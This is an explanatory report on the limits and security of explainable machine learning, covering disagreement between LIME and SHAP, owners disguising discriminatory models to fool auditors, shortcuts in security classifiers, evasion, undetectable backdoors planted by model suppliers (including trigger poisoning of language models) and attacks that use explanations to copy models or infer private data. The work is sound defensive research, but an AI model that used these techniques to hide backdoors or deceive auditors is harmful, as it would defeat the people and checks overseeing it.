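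The altered inputs can also be unrealistic. Most models can't make a prediction when inputs are missing, so common versions of SHAP fill the gaps with values from other people, as if the inputs were independent. This can produce a 19-year-old who has spent 30 years in the same job. The model never learned about such people, but its predictions for them still go into the explanation. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) compared real criminal records from the COMPAS data with copies altered using LIME's method, and found that the two were distributed very differently. Another version of SHAP accounts for the relationships between inputs, but it can attribute much of a prediction to a feature the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one it uses.

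Random sampling is another source of error. LIME creates its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same applicant can produce different weights, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty. An exact Shapley value requires a prediction for every combination of features, over a million for 20 features and over a billion for 30, so SHAP software often estimates the values from a sample. Larger samples reduce this error but take more computing time.

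More sampling cannot solve the problem of correlated inputs. In the earlier late-fee example, faithful explanations of two equally accurate models could name different causes. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, reports a proof, verified with the proof-checking software Lean, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when inputs are correlated and equally good models disagree about which matters more. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that crediting features one by one fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and recommends crediting groups instead. The lender could, for example, report one figure for missed payments and late fees together.

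### When the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of them, 22 said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described two explanations of the same loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal and another in which it counted towards approval.

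Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, a sampling version of SHAP called Kernel SHAP, and four methods based on gradients, which measure how fast a neural network's output changes as each input changes. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words in the same position. For images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about which large patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient methods had a correlation of only 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel.

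Random sampling probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement, because the team used samples large enough for the explanations to stabilize. The methods disagreed even about readable logistic regression models, though no more than about neural networks. They can disagree without any of them being wrong, because LIME estimates the effect of small changes to the input, while SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the input features. But few users have that distinction in mind when they ask why a bank refused a loan.

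The team also showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. In about a third of the answers, participants cited a method's theory or publication date, and in another third they cited which explanation better matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide for finding faults, because a faithful explanation of a faulty model should look strange. The paper also reports that 86% of practitioners either resolved disagreements with arbitrary rules or didn't know how to resolve them. That figure comes from only 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no answer and two used some measure of faithfulness.

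### What attribution cannot guarantee

When explanation methods disagree, one of them may still be right. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) tested whether users can rely on SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, to predict how a model will behave when an input changes. Researchers in one study of clinical trials used SHAP this way, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the results.

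This difficulty arises even in a model with a single input. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline average, so the only input gets the entire difference. If the model scores a customer at 60 and the average is 50, the input gets +10 whether increasing it slightly would raise or lower the customer's score, so the SHAP value doesn't show which way the score would move.

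Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity carries over to models with many inputs, under two assumptions. First, the input varies over a continuous range and the baseline includes some cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way near the customer and differently further away, as most neural networks are. Then no way of reading the SHAP values is guaranteed to beat random guessing about whether raising an input raises the output, or whether the input matters at all. For example, if a rule is right at least 80% of the time for every model whose output rises, it can be wrong 80% of the time for some model whose output falls.

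This worst-case result doesn't apply to linear models or cover LIME. Explanation methods might also do better on real models than in the worst case, so the team tested them on neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but were no better than guessing on images. The experiments did not include tree ensembles such as the bank's, so they don't show how often SHAP misleads people about those models.

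### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

A refused applicant may want to know whether the lender made a mistake. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves that counterfactuals, LIME and a related method called Anchors generally can't establish this. Anchors looks for a short rule, such as "two missed payments and high debt", that nearly always leads to the same decision for similar people.

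If a counterfactual shows that someone almost identical to the applicant would have got the loan, and people so alike should receive the same decision, then one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it could be the other person's approval. Anchors has the same limitation. LIME provides even weaker evidence. If its weights show that a higher income makes approval less likely, and its formula fits the model closely enough, this proves only that the model's risk estimate is inaccurate for someone similar to the applicant. Since most models are inaccurate for somebody, the lender has little reason to reverse its decision. These inferences also assume that the applicant's intuitions about lending are correct. If they aren't, the explanation provides no evidence about whether the decision was right.

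The theorems don't cover SHAP, and they don't make these explanations useless to applicants. If the lender names two missed payments and the applicant never missed any, the applicant has found an error in the data. But this depends on which explanation the lender gives. An applicant with a wrong debt figure on file might hear only about missed payments. This helps show why *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) calls counterfactuals an inefficient tool for finding such errors.

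Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision: data errors whose correction would change the decision, relevant facts that the model left out, and disagreement among equally good models. If 30 of 100 such models would approve the applicant, a lender that picked one at random had at least a 30% chance of picking one that gets this case wrong. They also recommend letting applicants see their data and run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

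### How an owner can make a model look innocent

A model's owner may use explanations to deceive others, whereas security guidance mostly assumes that the owner is defending the model against outsiders. Slack and colleagues consider a company that wants to use a discriminatory model, and a regulator that can query the model and run LIME or SHAP on it. They built classifiers that decided purely by race on two crime datasets and purely by gender on a German loan dataset, and then disguised them. The disguised models still discriminated in real cases, but according to the paper's summary, standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important in any test case.

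The company can also deceive people with a simplified copy of its model. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the title term as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. Using census income data and Florida criminal records, they searched for short rule lists that imitated an unfair model and found some that closely matched its decisions but were considerably less unfair.

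A close copy of a model can be much fairer than the model itself. Suppose a lender assesses 500 men and 500 women, and its model approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women. A rule list that matches the model's decisions for 95% of these people differs on 50 of them. If those 50 are all women whom the model refused, the list approves 50% of the women, and the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10. The lender could truthfully tell an auditor that its explanation is 95% faithful and still hide half of the disparity.

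In a later paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such explanations also hold up on cases they weren't built for and can carry over to other models. The researchers conclude that these explanations will be difficult to detect in practice. They propose measuring the risk by the range of unfairness among all the explanations that closely match a model. If that range is wide, the model's owner can choose an explanation that makes the model look fairer than it is.

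An owner may not need to build anything to mislead people, because it can choose which true explanation to give. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a refused applicant that they would have got the loan with twice the income, without mentioning that they would also have got it as a member of that group. A test of faithfulness will pass either explanation if both are true of the model.

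### The case for using them anyway

The best argument for post hoc explanations is that developers can treat them as leads to investigate. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether newsgroup messages were about Christianity or atheism, and it was right on 94% of messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The problem didn't lower the test score because the test messages had the same pattern. A developer can check a lead like this by deleting the word and running the model again, so the explanation doesn't have to be perfectly faithful to be useful.

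*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes a similar view and treats explanations as signals to use alongside other debugging and validation. It also proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. That would make the results less confusing, but the methods could still agree on a wrong explanation.

Developers can also test faithfulness. LIME's users can measure how well the short formula matches the model on the altered copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users the result. This check catches a poor fit, but it can't reveal whether the altered copies are unrealistic, because it relies on those same copies. Another test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy it loses. Outsiders can rarely run this test because they can rarely retrain the model. Krishna and colleagues conclude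 that no existing measure works for all models and settings.

Better estimators help with some of the other problems. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes Tree SHAP, a later version designed for tree models, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack by Slack and colleagues. But a more precise estimate does not determine which baseline to use or distinguish between models that share the same Shapley values, as the two fraud detectors did even when the values were calculated exactly.

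Direct access to the model offers a stronger remedy. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to know whether an input affects the output can change the input and look. They show that if the output can't change faster than some known rate L, an auditor who makes n random queries will detect an effect with a probability of at least:

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

Here ε is the size of the effect and δ is how far the auditor varies the input. With L equal to 1, five queries have a 92% chance of detecting a 1% change in the output when one input varies by 5%, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs the auditor has to vary together, and for ten inputs the same task takes about 20,000. A computer can run that many queries quickly, but a refused applicant filling in a web form can't. Unlimited queries also create a security risk, since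 an attacker could use them to copy the model.

Auditors who can see real decisions have an even simpler check, which is to compare outcomes by group. The models that Slack and colleagues disguised still decided every real case by race or gender, so this comparison would expose them immediately, whatever LIME or SHAP showed. Most discrimination is less blatant, and a gap between groups may have other causes, but a company can't hide the gap by choosing a more favorable explanation. The auditor needs to know each person's group, and needs proof that the record of decisions is complete and came from the model under audit.

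## What defenders find by inspecting a model

An auditor can compare outcomes by group without seeing the model, but a security team usually has access to it, and the NCSC wants the team to understand it too. Whether this makes the system more secure depends on what the team is looking for, because honest mistakes are much easier to find than something an attacker has hidden.

### Mistakes that test scores miss

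The best-known fault that people found by reading a model comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a US research project from the 1990s that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a rule-learning program trained on the same data produced a readable rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

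The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that relied on the prediction of low risk might have sent these patients home without the intensive care they needed.

The project decided not to use the neural network. Nobody had seen it make this mistake, but the researchers assumed it had learned the same pattern, and they worried about similar patterns that no rule had revealed. Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Its graphs showed the same asthma effect, which a doctor could remove by hand. Held-out test data would not have exposed the problem, just as it would not have exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting". Removing the effect might even lower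 the test score slightly.

Security classifiers also learn shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training data but not in real use. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) looked for shortcuts in published models using Trustee, a tool that builds a small decision tree to imitate a complex model. At its suggested settings, Trustee samples 30% of the data, trains a tree to reproduce the model's answers, and adds the cases the tree got wrong before the next attempt. After 50 attempts, it keeps the most faithful tree and prunes it to the few branches that cover the most cases. It repeats this whole process ten times and returns the tree that agrees best with the others. A network expert then has to judge whether the tree makes sense.

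One of the models, a neural network, distinguished VPN traffic, which travels through an encrypted connection, from ordinary traffic. Its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that the model finds) were at least 99.9%. Trustee reproduced all of its test decisions with three yes-or-no questions, each about a single byte. None of the three bytes was related to encryption. The recordings of ordinary traffic all began with an extra block of addressing information that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same byte position held different kinds of data in the two groups.

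| Model | What it relied on | What happened when that changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN detector | Header bytes | With the first 128 bytes scrambled, it did about as well as a coin flip | Jacobs and colleagues |
| Detector of Heartbleed attacks, which read a server's memory | Large replies and connections left open | It missed all 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection | Jacobs and colleagues |
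| nPrintML, an intrusion detector | A packet counter whose starting value depends on the sender's operating system | On a campus network, it recognised none of 1,344 denial-of-service attempts | Jacobs and colleagues |
| DREBIN, an Android malware detector | Which app store an app came from | Recall fell from 96% to 85% when all apps came from Google's store | Arp and colleagues |
| Two systems that identify a program's author | Unused code that programmers copy from one task to the next | Accuracy fell by 48% without that code | Arp and colleagues |

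Trustee's trees were better at revealing that something was wrong with the models than at predicting what they would do. According to the VPN tree, overwriting the three bytes should have made the network misclassify every VPN sample. Its accuracy didn't change, because it had learned other shortcuts in nearby bytes. The tree for the Heartbleed detector recognised attacks by the size of the server's replies. The 1,000 new attacks had replies of about the same size, so the tree would have classified them all as attacks, but the detector missed every one. Jacobs and colleagues had noticed the second clue, the open connections, only after removing reply size from the data and looking again. A tree can match a model on every test case and still be wrong about how the model will respond when an attacker changes the input.

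The last two rows of the table come from *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020). Arp, Quiring and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes, and every paper had at least three. Shortcuts were clearly present in 20% of the papers. In others the reviewers couldn't tell, because the researchers hadn't tried to explain their model's decisions.

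Arp and colleagues recommend explanation methods for finding shortcuts, but some of their most striking results come from an easier check, training a simple model on the same data. VulDeePecker is a neural network that looks for security flaws in source code. Explanations of its decisions highlighted brackets and commas, and were "still hard to interpret for a human". A linear classifier with one eighteenth as many parameters found 96% of the flaws, compared with VulDeePecker's 82%, at the same false alarm rate. Kitsune, an intrusion detector, computes 115 features for each packet and feeds them to an ensemble of neural networks. On a recording of Mirai, malware that infects household devices, it caught 88% of malicious packets at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, while a rule that only counted packets in a ten-second window caught 99.6%.

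The packet counter's success at detecting Mirai shows that the recording was too easy a test. Arp and colleagues don't claim that the counter would catch Mirai on a real network, where the attack would be a tiny share of the traffic. A team can therefore learn from a readable model even if it never deploys the model.

These results are the best evidence that inspection helps, because the researchers confirmed the faults by experiment. But they inspected research models and did not compare people who could see inside a model with people who couldn't. Looking at the data also helped, since Arp and colleagues first suspected VulDeePecker's shortcut when they read code samples by hand. Jacobs and colleagues say their few cases are not representative, and that finding no shortcut doesn't prove a model is sound.

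There is less evidence about repairs. When Arp and colleagues also removed the copied code from the training data, the two authorship systems recovered to within 6% and 7% of their original accuracy, using features that reflect more of how a person writes code. The repair measurably improved the systems, but the test did not include a programmer trying to disguise their style.

### Why a simple detector is no harder to fool

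Evasion means changing an input so that a deployed model misjudges it. Early spam filters were simple models that gave each word a weight and added up the weights. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) attacked two such filters by adding words common in legitimate email to spam. Without any feedback from the filter, 150 words or fewer were enough to get half of the blocked spam through. When the attacker could send test messages first, 30 words were enough. The attack works because the filter adds up the weights, so enough innocent words can outweigh any number of suspicious ones.

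More complicated models are not safer by default. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, found that boosted trees and random forests for recognising handwritten digits were extremely easy to evade. They made the boosted trees measurably more robust, with no loss of accuracy, by adding evasive examples to the training data in each round. This method did not require anyone to inspect the model.

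The fraud score from the first section has a similar weakness. It flags payments at six points, but a payment of ordinary size can reach only five, so it is never flagged. Anyone who reads the scoring rules can easily find this gap. The bank can then close it, but a fraudster who knows the rules can exploit it by splitting one large payment into several ordinary ones.

Arp and colleagues warn that a model relying on only a few features may be easier to evade than one that spreads its weight over many and accounts for attackers. This could be a weakness of very short rule lists. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, says there may be an inherent trade-off between interpretability and security, but cites other research rather than measuring it. The spam filter and tree ensemble examples suggest that readability is a poor guide to how easily a model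 can be fooled.

A simple model does let its owner calculate how much an input has to change before the decision flips. A linear detector compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, as the lender's formula does, and the margin is the distance between the two. If an attacker can change every feature by up to some amount ε, the total can move by at most ε times the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs. The smallest ε that can flip the decision is therefore:

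ε = margin / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Suppose a detector has two features with weights of 2 and 1, and a malicious input scores 0.6 above the threshold. Then ε is 0.6 divided by the sum of the weights, or 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. An attacker who lowers both features by 0.2 reduces the score by 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.6, which brings it down to the threshold. Changing each feature by less than 0.2 cannot do this. The owner can establish this limit from the weights and the score, without considering particular attacks.

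The guaranteed distance may be tiny. With 100 features that each have a weight of 1, the same margin gives an ε of 0.006. The formula also assumes that the features are on comparable scales and that the attacker makes a small change to each. A spammer who adds 30 words, or a fraudster who splits a payment, is not limited to such changes. For an attacker who changes one feature a lot, the owner divides the margin by that feature's weight, which gives 0.3 for the first feature and 0.6 for the second. The calculation doesn't measure how much money or effort the change would take, which matters more for fraud than the size of the change.

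Small decision trees allow a similar calculation, because the owner can check every leaf that gives a different answer and find the closest. For large tree ensembles, Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding the smallest evasive change is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on all ensembles as they grow. Their software still found the smallest changes for the digit models. With a simple model, the owner can compute an exact guarantee quickly, even if that guarantee is weak.

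### Behaviour that someone planted on purpose

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The classifier does well on the bank's tests, but the company has planted a backdoor in it and secretly tells applicants, for a fee, which digits of the requested amount to change to get approved. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in some cases the bank cannot discover the backdoor, however carefully it checks.

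Their first construction uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. The company adds a check to the classifier that treats some digits of the application as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier changes its answer. The bank would have to forge a signature to see anything unusual by querying the model. If the bank can read the model's code, it may well notice the check, since this construction doesn't hide it, but the bank still couldn't produce an application that passes the check.

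The second construction defeats even a bank that can see everything. It applies to a network with one hidden layer of "random features":

decision = sign of Σ wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the application, and gᵢ and bᵢ are numbers that the training procedure is supposed to draw at random. Training sets only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest company draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution with a hidden direction in it. Adding a secret vector to x then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the decision. To tell the doctored numbers from properly drawn ones, a defender would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are too hard for any computer.

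| What the bank can do | Where the company can hide a backdoor | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Only query the model | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| See all the weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| See all the weights | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative totals | A statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard |

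The full-access results don't cover points scores, additive models on ordinary inputs, boosted trees or typical deep networks. Goldwasser and colleagues call them a proof of concept, since developers normally go on training every layer. The cosine backdoor also has practical weaknesses. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can work out the secret vector and use it on any other application. An attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger attacks than the key provides, according to Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

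Bogdanov and colleagues show that undetectable backdoors can also be planted in some deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which an attacker might use to cause a false match. The clean and backdoored models are so similar statistically that no one could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. Other researchers have proposed ways to hide backdoors in any network, including language models, but these rely on a still-impractical method of scrambling programs, according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026).

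Readable models have an advantage against this kind of attack. The margin formula holds no matter who chose the weights or why. If the bank uses a linear score on ordinary inputs and an application is 0.6 below the approval threshold, an attacker with a secret key still can't get it approved with changes smaller than the formula requires. A three-line points score also has no room for a signature check. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) offers some theoretical support for readable models more broadly. It finds that for decision trees of moderate size, under an assumption about how the inputs are distributed, defending against a backdoor is easier than learning the tree from data. These mathematical arguments don't establish how often banks would catch a dishonest supplier in practice.

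Visible weights alone don't give this protection. The cosine network also ends in a weighted sum, but the inputs to that sum are mixtures that a loan officer can't interpret, like the principal components in the credit study.

Defenders have better prospects when the attacker can only poison the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who plant the trigger only through the labels on training examples. If a model can learn the trigger from those examples, a defender with full access and as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training procedure. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attack fails. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the trigger depended on a single secret position, and both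 stayed at chance when the trigger was cryptographically hard.

But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which usually come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigating a past attack. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a trigger from detecting a backdoor, and proves nothing about detection. The defender succeeds by retraining a model, so the result isn't evidence that inspecting one works.

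Since some backdoors are undetectable, Goldwasser and colleagues discuss defences that don't require finding them. The company could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but it could still plant a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers used in training. A truthful record of the code and data would not reveal this backdoor, so the bank would also have to supply or verify the random numbers. Training the model a little further may not remove a backdoor, because the company can build the network so that further training has no effect.

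The bank could also average the model's answers over many copies of an application, each with random noise added. This gives even a complex model some protection against small changes, similar to the margin guarantee, without anyone having to understand it. But more noise makes the answers less accurate, and a company that knows the noise level can design a trigger large enough to still work despite it.

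### Explanations in security operations

Analysts in a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks, may see hundreds or thousands of alerts and suffer from "alert fatigue", according to *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026). The paper argues that explanations help analysts confirm an attack and repair the damage. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025), a survey, adds that they can help teams investigate incidents and adapt their defences.

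The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Arp and colleagues describe a detector that catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events. With 100 harmless events for every attack, it produces 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones, and with 10,000 it produces about 100 false alarms for each real one. Explanations would save analysts a lot of work if they made false alarms quicker to dismiss without leading analysts to dismiss more real attacks.

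*PROVEX* (2025) comes closest to testing this. It adds three explanation methods to KAIROS, a detector that represents activity on a computer as a graph, and reports that on one dataset the explanations were consistent with the known steps of the attacks. This is a useful check, but it covers only real attacks, and analysts also need to know whether explanations of false alarms look different. *PROVEX* argues that explanations benefit analysts because even a detector with 99% accuracy is of limited value if the people who respond to its alerts don't understand or trust it. It calls for tests in more settings and against attackers who try to manipulate the explanations.

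*L-XAIDS* (2025) predicts that explanations from an intrusion detector that uses LIME "will enhance" a team's ability to spot attacks that the detector has labelled harmless. This seems doubtful in everyday work, because a missed attack produces no alert. Analysts would have to read explanations for the traffic that the detector let through, which is nearly all of it. Explanations might be more useful for this after an incident, when investigators already know which traffic to look at.

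*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends that researchers stop judging such explanations by how plausible they look. It cites criteria from earlier research, including whether an explanation accurately describes the model, is stable from one run to the next and withstands manipulation. These are better tests than plausibility, but an explanation could pass them all and still not help an analyst decide faster or more accurately. Finding that out requires experiments with analysts. Jacobs and colleagues, who built Trustee for network operators, left user studies with operators and security experts for future work.

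## What explanations reveal to attackers

An explanation that helps a security team understand its model can help an attacker understand it too. Attackers use explanations to build a working copy of a model (model extraction), to find out whether a particular record was in its training data (membership inference), and to reconstruct private data about a person (model inversion). Explanations also show people how to get a better decision next time, honestly or dishonestly.

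### How one answer can reveal a whole formula

An applicant learns very little from a bare refusal. Our lender refuses anyone whose log-odds of default are above zero, so the applicant knows only that theirs were, and countless formulas would fit that. Now suppose the refusal letter states the 69% risk and breaks it down into 1.6 for missed payments, 1.5 for high debt and −0.3 for years in the job. The applicant knows their own inputs, which are two missed payments, high debt (counted as 1) and three years in the job. They can divide each contribution by the input behind it:

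missed payments: 1.6 / 2 = 0.8

high debt: 1.5 / 1 = 1.5

years in job: −0.3 / 3 = −0.1

The contributions add up to 2.8. A 69% risk corresponds to log-odds of 0.8, so the constant is 0.8 − 2.8 = −2.0. The applicant now has the complete formula and can work out the lender's decision for anybody. They would have needed at least four answers if the lender had given only risk figures, because the formula has four unknown numbers.

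Leaving out the risk figure protects only the constant, and not very well. The refusal shows that the constant is above −2.8. If the lender approves someone whose contributions add up to 1.5, the constant must also be below −1.5.

SHAP values would slow the applicant down slightly, because they compare each input with an average that the applicant may not know. With an average of 0.5 missed payments, our applicant's SHAP value for missed payments is 1.2, and someone with four missed payments gets 2.8. Dividing the difference of 1.6 by the two extra missed payments gives the weight of 0.8 again. Two letters are enough to find every weight this way if the applicants differ on every input.

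An additive model with curves gives away less per letter, because each letter reveals only one point on each curve.

### Copying a complex model

A complex model has no short list of weights to recover, but explanations based on gradients still reveal how it behaves near each case. To measure how much this helps someone copy a model, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, trained copies of image classifiers on either the original model's predictions alone or its predictions and gradients together. For a neural network that recognises handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without them.

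The number of queries exaggerates the difference in information, because each gradient contains a number for each of the image's 784 pixels. An attacker without access to gradients could estimate one by changing the pixels one at a time, which would take 784 extra queries per image. But providers can count, charge for and limit queries, so needing fewer of them helps an attacker in practice.

Gradients gave a smaller advantage with larger models. For two bigger networks that classify colour photos, they cut the queries needed to reach 75% accuracy by a factor of about 10. They helped very little when Milli and colleagues used one of these networks to copy the other, as an attacker who guessed the wrong design might. Smoothing the gradients, which makes them easier for people to read, offered practically no protection. The experiments covered only gradients and images, so they don't show how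 many letters someone would need to copy a bank's tree ensemble.

Counterfactual explanations also help attackers copy a model, because each one gives them a point just across the decision boundary. *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), describes how this method developed. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs used 1,000 queries to build a copy that agreed with the original on about 93% of cases in a census income dataset. Khouna and colleagues later recovered decision trees and random forests exactly, provided the service always returned the closest counterfactual.

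### How attackers obtain explanations

Security studies often call an attack "black-box" when the attacker can't see the model's parameters. Oksuz and colleagues argue that this label hides large differences in what the attacker does see, and sort attacks by how the attacker gets the explanation:

| How the attacker gets it | In the lender's case | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The service returns it | An applicant reads their own refusal letter | Less detail, limits on queries |
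| The attacker works it out from predictions | Someone submits many similar applications and runs LIME on the answers | Limits on predictions too |
| Someone else's explanation gets out | A customer posts their letter online, or a thief steals it | Secure storage, early deletion |
| The attacker has inside access | A contractor sees data from debugging | Tighter access for staff and suppliers |
| The organisation publishes a model | The lender puts a rule list on its website | Privacy tests before publication |

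Turning off explanations closes only the first of these routes completely. The lender can't recall a rule list once it is online, so limiting queries then does nothing.

To measure how much an explanation adds to the danger, Oksuz and colleagues compare two versions of the same attack:

added leakage = success with predictions and explanations − success with predictions alone

To measure how much explanations help an attacker, a study must compare attacks with and without them while keeping the attacker's background knowledge and number of queries the same. Many studies change several things at once, which makes explanations look more dangerous than they may be. For example, Liu and colleagues used explanations to choose which parts of an image to alter, and their attack identified training images much better than older attacks did. But their attack still beat the older ones by a wide margin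 when they altered the images without using explanations.

Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. In one of their earlier studies, LIME and SHAP helped them copy a logistic regression for breast cancer with 100 queries, but didn't help them copy image classifiers pixel by pixel. Counterfactuals leaked information about which records were in the training data on a dataset of home-equity loans, while several tests on other datasets were close to chance. A lender therefore has to attack its own system to find out what leaks, rather than pick a safe explanation method from a list.

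### Who was in the training data

Learning that someone's record was in a training set can reveal something private about them. If a hospital trained its model only on cancer patients, anyone in the data had cancer. A model's predictions tend to be more confident for records it was trained on, so those records often lie further from the decision boundary. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) found that gradient-based explanations can leak membership because they contain information about this boundary.

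A counterfactual gives the attacker a more direct measure, because its distance from the original input shows roughly how far away the boundary is. In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network that predicts from brain-wave readings whether a person's eyes are open. The attack judged membership correctly for 58% of records using predictions alone and for 77% with counterfactuals, which is close to the comparison that Oksuz and colleagues ask for. The preprint covers only two datasets, but counterfactuals usually helped the attack on the other one too.

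An explanation method that resists one attack may not resist another. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shokri and colleagues could not extract a useful signal from LIME about whether a record was in the training data. Hamdache and colleagues then used LIME's short linear formula to estimate the distance to the model's decision boundary. Their highest reported success rate across tests of LIME and counterfactuals was 0.95, but typical rates were lower.

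### Private data behind an explanation

Anyone who has worked out the lender's weights can also use them to recover another customer's data from that customer's letter. If the letter lists contributions of 1.6, 1.5 and −0.3, they can divide these by the weights 0.8, 1.5 and −0.1 and learn that the customer has two missed payments, high debt and three years in the job, even if the letter doesn't mention any of these facts.

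*Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (Luo, Jiang and Xiao, 2022) used explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM to show that an attacker can estimate a person's inputs to a complex model from the Shapley values in that person's report. The attacker first submits other data to learn how inputs relate to Shapley values. With 100 queries and a dataset of similar people, the estimates were off by an average of 10% of each feature's range, which would be four years if years in the job ranged from 0 to 40.

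In one comparison by Luo and colleagues, guessing values at random from the same dataset gave an average error of about 19%, so part of the attacker's accuracy comes from knowing what customers are usually like. The same attack on LIME reports did hardly better than guessing. They also found that the most important features, which explanations are supposed to highlight, were the easiest to recover. The target's record doesn't need to have been in the training data, so measures that stop a model memorising that data don't prevent this attack.

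### What a published model gives away

A readable model can leak training data even without explanations. Suppose a lender publishes a decision tree and the number of past loans at the end of each branch. One branch covers people with high debt, at least four missed payments and 30 or more years in the same job, and it contains a single loan, which defaulted. A neighbour who knows that someone who fits this description borrowed from the lender can tell that the person defaulted.

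*Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* (2023) treats leakage of training data as intrinsic to releasing an interpretable model. An attacker can use a decision tree's structure to narrow down which training sets could have produced it, and the paper extends this method to rule lists. *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (2024) extends the approach to forests by combining information from several trees. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Naretto and colleagues found that a simplified, readable copy of a complex model could reveal more than the original about which records were in the training data.

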